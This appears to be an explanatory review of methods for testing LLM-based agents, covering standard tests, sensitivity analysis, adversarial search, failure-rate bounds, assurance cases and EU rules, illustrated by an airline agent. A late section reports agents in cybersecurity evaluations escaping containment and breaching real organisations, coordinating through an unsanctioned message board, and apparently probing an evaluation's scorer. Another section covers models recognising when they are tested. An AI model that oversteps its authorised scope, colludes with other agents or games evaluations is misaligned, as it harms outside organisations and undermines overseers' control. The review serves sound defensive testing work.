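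Selection was less dependable on the airline tasks from tau-bench, where a fifth of the benchmark is only ten tasks. The median error was 10.8 points with random selection and 13.0 with Category Partition. The best strategies found eight failures in the ten tasks, compared with 5.9 for random selection. Many of the airline tasks contain known errors, which may have caused some of these failures.

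These results don't measure how well a strategy detects damage from an update, because the study did not compare any agent before and after a change. The hardest tasks may be a poor choice for detecting such damage, since a new version can't do worse on a task that the old version already failed. A regression suite therefore needs tasks that the old version usually passed.

### One harness bug and one brittle decision

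Two invented faults in the airline agent show what each method would find. The first is in the harness. A developer rewrites the code that reads tool calls, and the new version converts any all-digit value to a number. The model correctly passes on the customer's confirmation number, 004512, but the harness changes it to 4512. The tool accepts any value, so it returns a success message.

The second fault is a brittle decision. The triage agent sends "Please change my seat to 12C" to the seat-booking agent 95% of the time, but "I'd rather be in 12C" only 40% of the time.

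In a standard test for the harness bug, a tester prepares a model reply that contains 004512 and checks the stored value. The test fails every time and leads to the faulty code. A suite that used only ABC123 would miss the bug, but branch coverage would show that no test had run the code for all-digit values. A test of the routing decision with a prepared reply always passes, because the reply already contains the handover. If the tester uses the real model with the second wording, the test fails 60% of the time and looks flaky. A team that runs a flaky test up to three times and accepts any pass would miss the fault 78% of the time.

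*Sensitivity analysis.* Changing the confirmation number reveals the harness bug, but rewording the request doesn't, because every wording works with ABC123 and fails with 004512. The tester then has to compare the model's output with the value that reached the tool, or they may blame the model for dropping the zeros. The routing decision is much easier to test. In 20 runs of each wording, the triage agent should choose correctly about 19 times with the first and 8 times with the second. Each run needs only one model call because the tester can stop after the handover. But the tester has to think of the second wording, or have a program generate it.

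*Adversarial testing.* A search for conversations in which the agent changes someone else's booking might find the harness bug if 4512 belonged to another passenger. Feedback from tool calls wouldn't guide the search to the bug, because the agent calls the same tools in the same order either way. A search for misrouted requests would quickly succeed with the second wording, but it would also have a 64% chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts with the first. The tester therefore has to repeat the successful input to learn whether the decision is brittle or the misrouting happened by chance.

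| | Standard tests with prepared replies | Sensitivity analysis | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults it finds best | Bugs in the harness and tools | Decisions that change when they shouldn't | Rare or deliberately provoked failures |
| Oracle | An exact expected value | Success rates under two or more conditions | A definition of the forbidden outcome |
| Repeatability | Same result every time | Rates vary, but less with more runs | A successful input may fail when repeated |
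| Coverage | Lines, branches and planted faults | The tasks and changes that the tester chose | Whatever the search reaches |
| Locating the cause | Usually easy | Identifies the input, but not always the faulty step | Often needs replay |
| Cost | Almost nothing to run, but time to write | Tens to hundreds of runs per comparison | From a few runs to many thousands |
| After a model update | Still checks the harness, but can't detect changes in the model | Needs new runs under every condition | Old attacks serve as regression tests, but finding new ones needs a new search |

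### Has anyone compared the three on the same agent?

None of these seven works applies all three methods to one agent. Xiong and colleagues compare their generated tests only with those from other test generators, and Asgari and colleagues compare ways of choosing tasks for a single kind of test. The differences listed in the table are therefore based on separate studies and on how the methods work.

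A direct comparison would plant faults in copies of one agent, give each method the same budget, and count the distinct faults it found. The choice of faults could decide the result, because small changes to the code would favour standard tests, while ambiguous instructions would favour methods that run the real model. A fair experiment would need both kinds, preferably in the proportions that developers find in agents already in use.

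## What test results can support: rare failures, test conditions and field incidents

Counting the planted faults each method finds would show which method detects them best. An airline deciding whether to release its agent also needs to know how often the agent will fail in use, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the airline agent changes the wrong booking with an unknown probability *p* in each conversation. If *n* test conversations are independent and representative of real use, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

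(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A test of 300 runs without a failure therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the tester decides in advance to allow one or two failures, the test needs more runs.

| Failures in the test | Runs to support 1% | Runs to support 1 in 1,000 | Runs to support 1 in 10,000 |
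|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence of this kind means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. This can easily be misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

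To pass reliably, an agent must also fail much less often than the claimed 1%. One that fails in 0.5% of conversations has only a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. Teams may then be tempted to repeat the test, which undermines the result. If a team runs up to ten batches of 300 and reports a clean one, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 40% chance of passing.

Repeated runs of the same requests provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different requests. Suppose the 300 runs are 20 repeats of 15 requests, and the agent always handles a given request the same way. The test then contains only 15 independent observations, and the upper limit is 18%, not 1%.

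If the oracle misses one failure in five, the limit rises to 3.75/*n*. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1% of correct runs, a 30,000-run test produces about 300 false alarms for someone to review.

### Why testing alone can't establish very high reliability

For some aircraft systems, the required probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates how long it would take to test such a claim. One copy of the system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

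Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after developers removed the first bug to 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

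Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A customer-service agent has some of this advantage because testers can run many simulated conversations at once, but they still have to pay for each run and check the result. If an airline with a million conversations a year wanted a limit of one privacy breach per million, it would need about three million test runs without a breach. At 45 cents each, the average in Asgari and colleagues' coding benchmark, the runs would cost $1.35 million for one version of the agent.

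Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion after considering whether a good development process, formal proofs or the record of earlier products could fill the gap left by testing. Each depends on assumptions that may be wrong, such as the assumption that the new product resembles the earlier ones. In their analysis, combining a successful development process with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

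They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. UK nuclear guidelines of the time didn't let assessors assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The airline could have its booking system reject any change unless the confirmation number belongs to the customer who is signed in. Most of the evidence that wrong changes are prevented would then come from ordinary code, which is much easier to test.

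If an agent and its checker each fail once in 1,000 conversations, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. A second language model is a particularly doubtful checker, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They stand by it but reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test harness and the oracle mattered more. These doubts also matter for agents, whose oracles are often language models.

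### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/*n* limit doesn't take into account what the airline knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and is then updated with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify the probabilities they would have to assign to every possible failure rate.

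Zhao and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most some target ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After *n* clean runs, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remainder just above the claimed limit *p*. The confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is then at least

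θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^n].

For a target of 1 in 1,000 and a claimed limit of 1%, this gives the following test lengths.

| Prior confidence that the target has been met | Clean runs for 95% confidence in the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 20% | 479 |

Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the number of test runs needed, but an assessor with weak evidence may need more than 300. The comparison with 300 is only rough because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the road testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

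The 80% is difficult to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, met their targets. Some industrial software has a long record of this kind, but LLM-based agents have hardly any. An airline could defend high confidence in a short piece of code that checks seats, but would struggle to defend the same figure for a model's choice of specialist.

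Several lines of evidence can also support a claim together. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, observational data, benchmarks and red teaming, in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. This works best if the methods don't share a weakness. For example, three evaluations that use the same language model as a judge may all miss the same failures.

None of these replies makes an extreme claim easy to support, but more modest claims can be worth making. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Strigini (2025) adds that a formal probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish and help identify a more modest one that testers could support with further evidence.

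### From a discovered failure to a failure rate

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing that looks for faults from testing that supports a decision to accept a system. Fault-finding tests favour difficult and suspicious cases, while acceptance testing is meant to reproduce intended use. The number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability, as an old study of nine large IBM software products illustrates. About a third of the faults observed in that study each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years on average. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

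The operational profile connects the two kinds of testing. If *P*(*x*) is the share of conversations with request *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the agent fails on it, the overall failure probability is

Σ *P*(*x*) *p*(*x*).

A successful adversarial search shows that *p*(*x*) is above zero for at least one request. With repeated runs, the tester can also estimate *p*(*x*). Neither result gives *P*(*x*). For example, the triage agent misroutes the wording "I'd rather be in 12C" 60% of the time. If 2% of customers used that wording, it would cause failures in 1.2% of conversations. If one in 100,000 used it, it would cause failures in six conversations in a million.

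Testers can estimate an agent's failure rate in real use from deliberately difficult tests if they know how they selected the tests. Suppose ambiguous requests make up 2% of real conversations but half of a 1,000-run test. The agent fails on 50 of the 500 ambiguous requests and one of the 500 ordinary ones, a raw failure rate of 5.1%. Weighting each group by its share of real conversations, a simple form of importance sampling, gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.4%.

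The correction requires a reliable operational profile and a test that includes every kind of request customers make. It is much harder to apply to an adaptive search, which chooses each input in response to earlier results. Hostile inputs are a further problem because their frequency changes as attackers send more of whatever works.

Rejecting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If the airline claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the agent fails twice in 100 representative runs, the claim is almost certainly wrong. An agent that met the claimed rate would fail at least twice in only about one in 20,000 such 100-run tests.

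### After a change of model or prompt

A test result applies to the version that was tested. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, Pan and colleagues recommend documenting the change and retesting the affected parts. Unit tests of the seat-update tool may still be valid after a change of model, but 300 clean conversations with the old model don't count as tests of the new one.

Evidence from an old version of an agent can sometimes support claims about a new one. Suppose the airline is 95% confident, in the Bayesian sense, that the old agent's failure rate is below 1%, and 90% confident that a new prompt hasn't raised it. It can then be at least 85% confident that the new version's failure rate is also below 1%, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. After five such changes, this lower bound falls to 45%.

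*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more refined methods for applying evidence gathered before an update to the updated system. Some of them assume that the update is an improvement, an assumption that needs its own support. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that after a long series of fixes to some large systems, the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. Similarly, a prompt edit that repairs one conversation could make others worse.

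Comparing the two versions directly doesn't help much with rare failures. By the formula for paired runs, detecting a rise from one failure in 10,000 runs to two takes about 235,000 runs of each version.

### Counting failures in real use

After release, customers' conversations come from the true operational profile, and the airline can estimate a failure rate if it counts conversations as well as failures. Pan and colleagues show why both counts matter with data on self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The events they count are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode.

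| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove the most miles. Pan and colleagues can't distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from zero after correcting for variation in the monthly counts. A simple model that treats disengagements as independent gives weak evidence of a decline, but the counts varied about twice as much as that model allows. Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction.

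A disengagement isn't a crash, and the count omits any hazard that neither the car nor its driver detected. An airline that counted only complaints would also miss failures, because a customer may not discover a wrong seat until boarding. Comparing a random sample of conversations with the resulting bookings would find some of these failures.

Pan and colleagues know of no public field data that record agents' exposure over time. Registries of AI incidents help developers learn how agents fail, but they don't record how many tasks the agents completed without an incident, so developers can't calculate an incident rate from them.

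### Three incidents and the tests that might have exposed them

In 2025, a Deloitte Australia report for the government turned out to contain apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. Pan and colleagues class this mainly as a failure of provenance. An oracle that looked up every reference and compared every quotation with its source could have caught both kinds of error before publication, without an adversarial search.

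In the second incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were being tested in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

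In the third case, which was similar, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to an Anadolu Agency report that month. Pan and colleagues also cite incident reports from the UK AI Security Institute and Meta. In their general description of such cases, agents defeated the intended containment or used an available network connection while testers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards.

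A standard integration test could have exposed some of these weaknesses without running a model. Before the evaluation, a script could try to contact outside addresses and other agents' workspaces, and the test would fail if any connection succeeded. But a script tries only the routes its author thought of, and a capable agent may find others. Testers could also run an adversarial search for ways out, inside a second layer of isolation with harmless decoy targets. Pan and colleagues recommend verifying targets, blocking all but approved destinations, and isolating the system automatically when traffic crosses the boundary.

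If isolation fails in the original test and 1,200 agents share messages, they don't provide 1,200 independent runs, because one agent's discovery can change the results of hundreds of others. The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate would then be far too low.

Internal tests can also prevent incidents. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A company can shelve a release without knowing how often the failure would occur in use, if it considers the observed failures serious enough.

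### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Test runs represent real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether recorded conversations and agent runs came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Further evidence comes from the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which METR concluded seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

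A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If its behaviour does change, a larger test won't correct the error, because every extra run has the same bias. A tester can look for this effect with a paired perturbation. For example, the airline's test customers all have the confirmation number ABC123, which looks like a placeholder. Running the same requests with realistic numbers, names and typing errors would show whether these cues affect the agent. A null result would apply only to the cues the tester changed.

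### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Pan and colleagues propose a version called a reliability case and recommend writing one before giving a system more autonomy. A reliability case for the airline agent might contain the following entries.

| Element | Airline agent |
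|---|---|
| Intended function | Answers questions and changes seats on the customer's own booking |
| Operating conditions | Text chat in English, with named versions of the model, prompts and tools |
| Failure | A change to another booking, a wrong seat, or a false statement about a change |
| Measure | Failures per 1,000 conversations, by severity |
| Tests | Unit tests of the seat check, 3,000 representative runs, fault injection and adversarial search |
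| Monitoring | Weekly comparison of sampled conversations with bookings |
| Limits and renewal | Excludes attacks spread over several conversations; lapses when the model, a prompt or a tool changes |

Each kind of test supports a different part of the argument. If the representative runs show no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Unit tests support the claim that the tool rejects non-existent seats, whatever the model does. Fault injection tests whether the agent reports an uncertain change honestly. An adversarial search adds some confidence if it finds nothing. If it finds a wrong booking change, any claim that such changes are impossible is false, and the airline has to fix the fault or narrow the claim.

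The safety case also has to stay current. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes storing each item of evidence with a version number and a list of the inputs that produced it, including their versions. Software can then find every result that depends on an outdated component. If the airline changed its triage prompt, for example, the search would flag the 3,000 conversations but not the unit tests of the seat tool.

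An assurance case organises judgments that people still have to make. According to Huo and colleagues, agent testing has no widely accepted standard of adequacy, and each project chooses its own acceptable failure threshold. With an assurance case, a reviewer can at least see the chosen threshold and question it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no general failure rate either. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness. Systems must withstand faults in themselves and their surroundings as far as possible, and providers must protect them against manipulated inputs and other attacks. Under Article 9, providers must set measures and probability thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them.

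These duties don't apply yet. According to the *National Law Review* in July 2026, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has explicitly required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those classified as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial tests as part of their model evaluations. An airline that builds a seat-change agent on such a model would not normally take on this duty, and the agent itself would probably not count as high-risk. The developer's tests would also not cover the airline's own prompts, tools and booking system.
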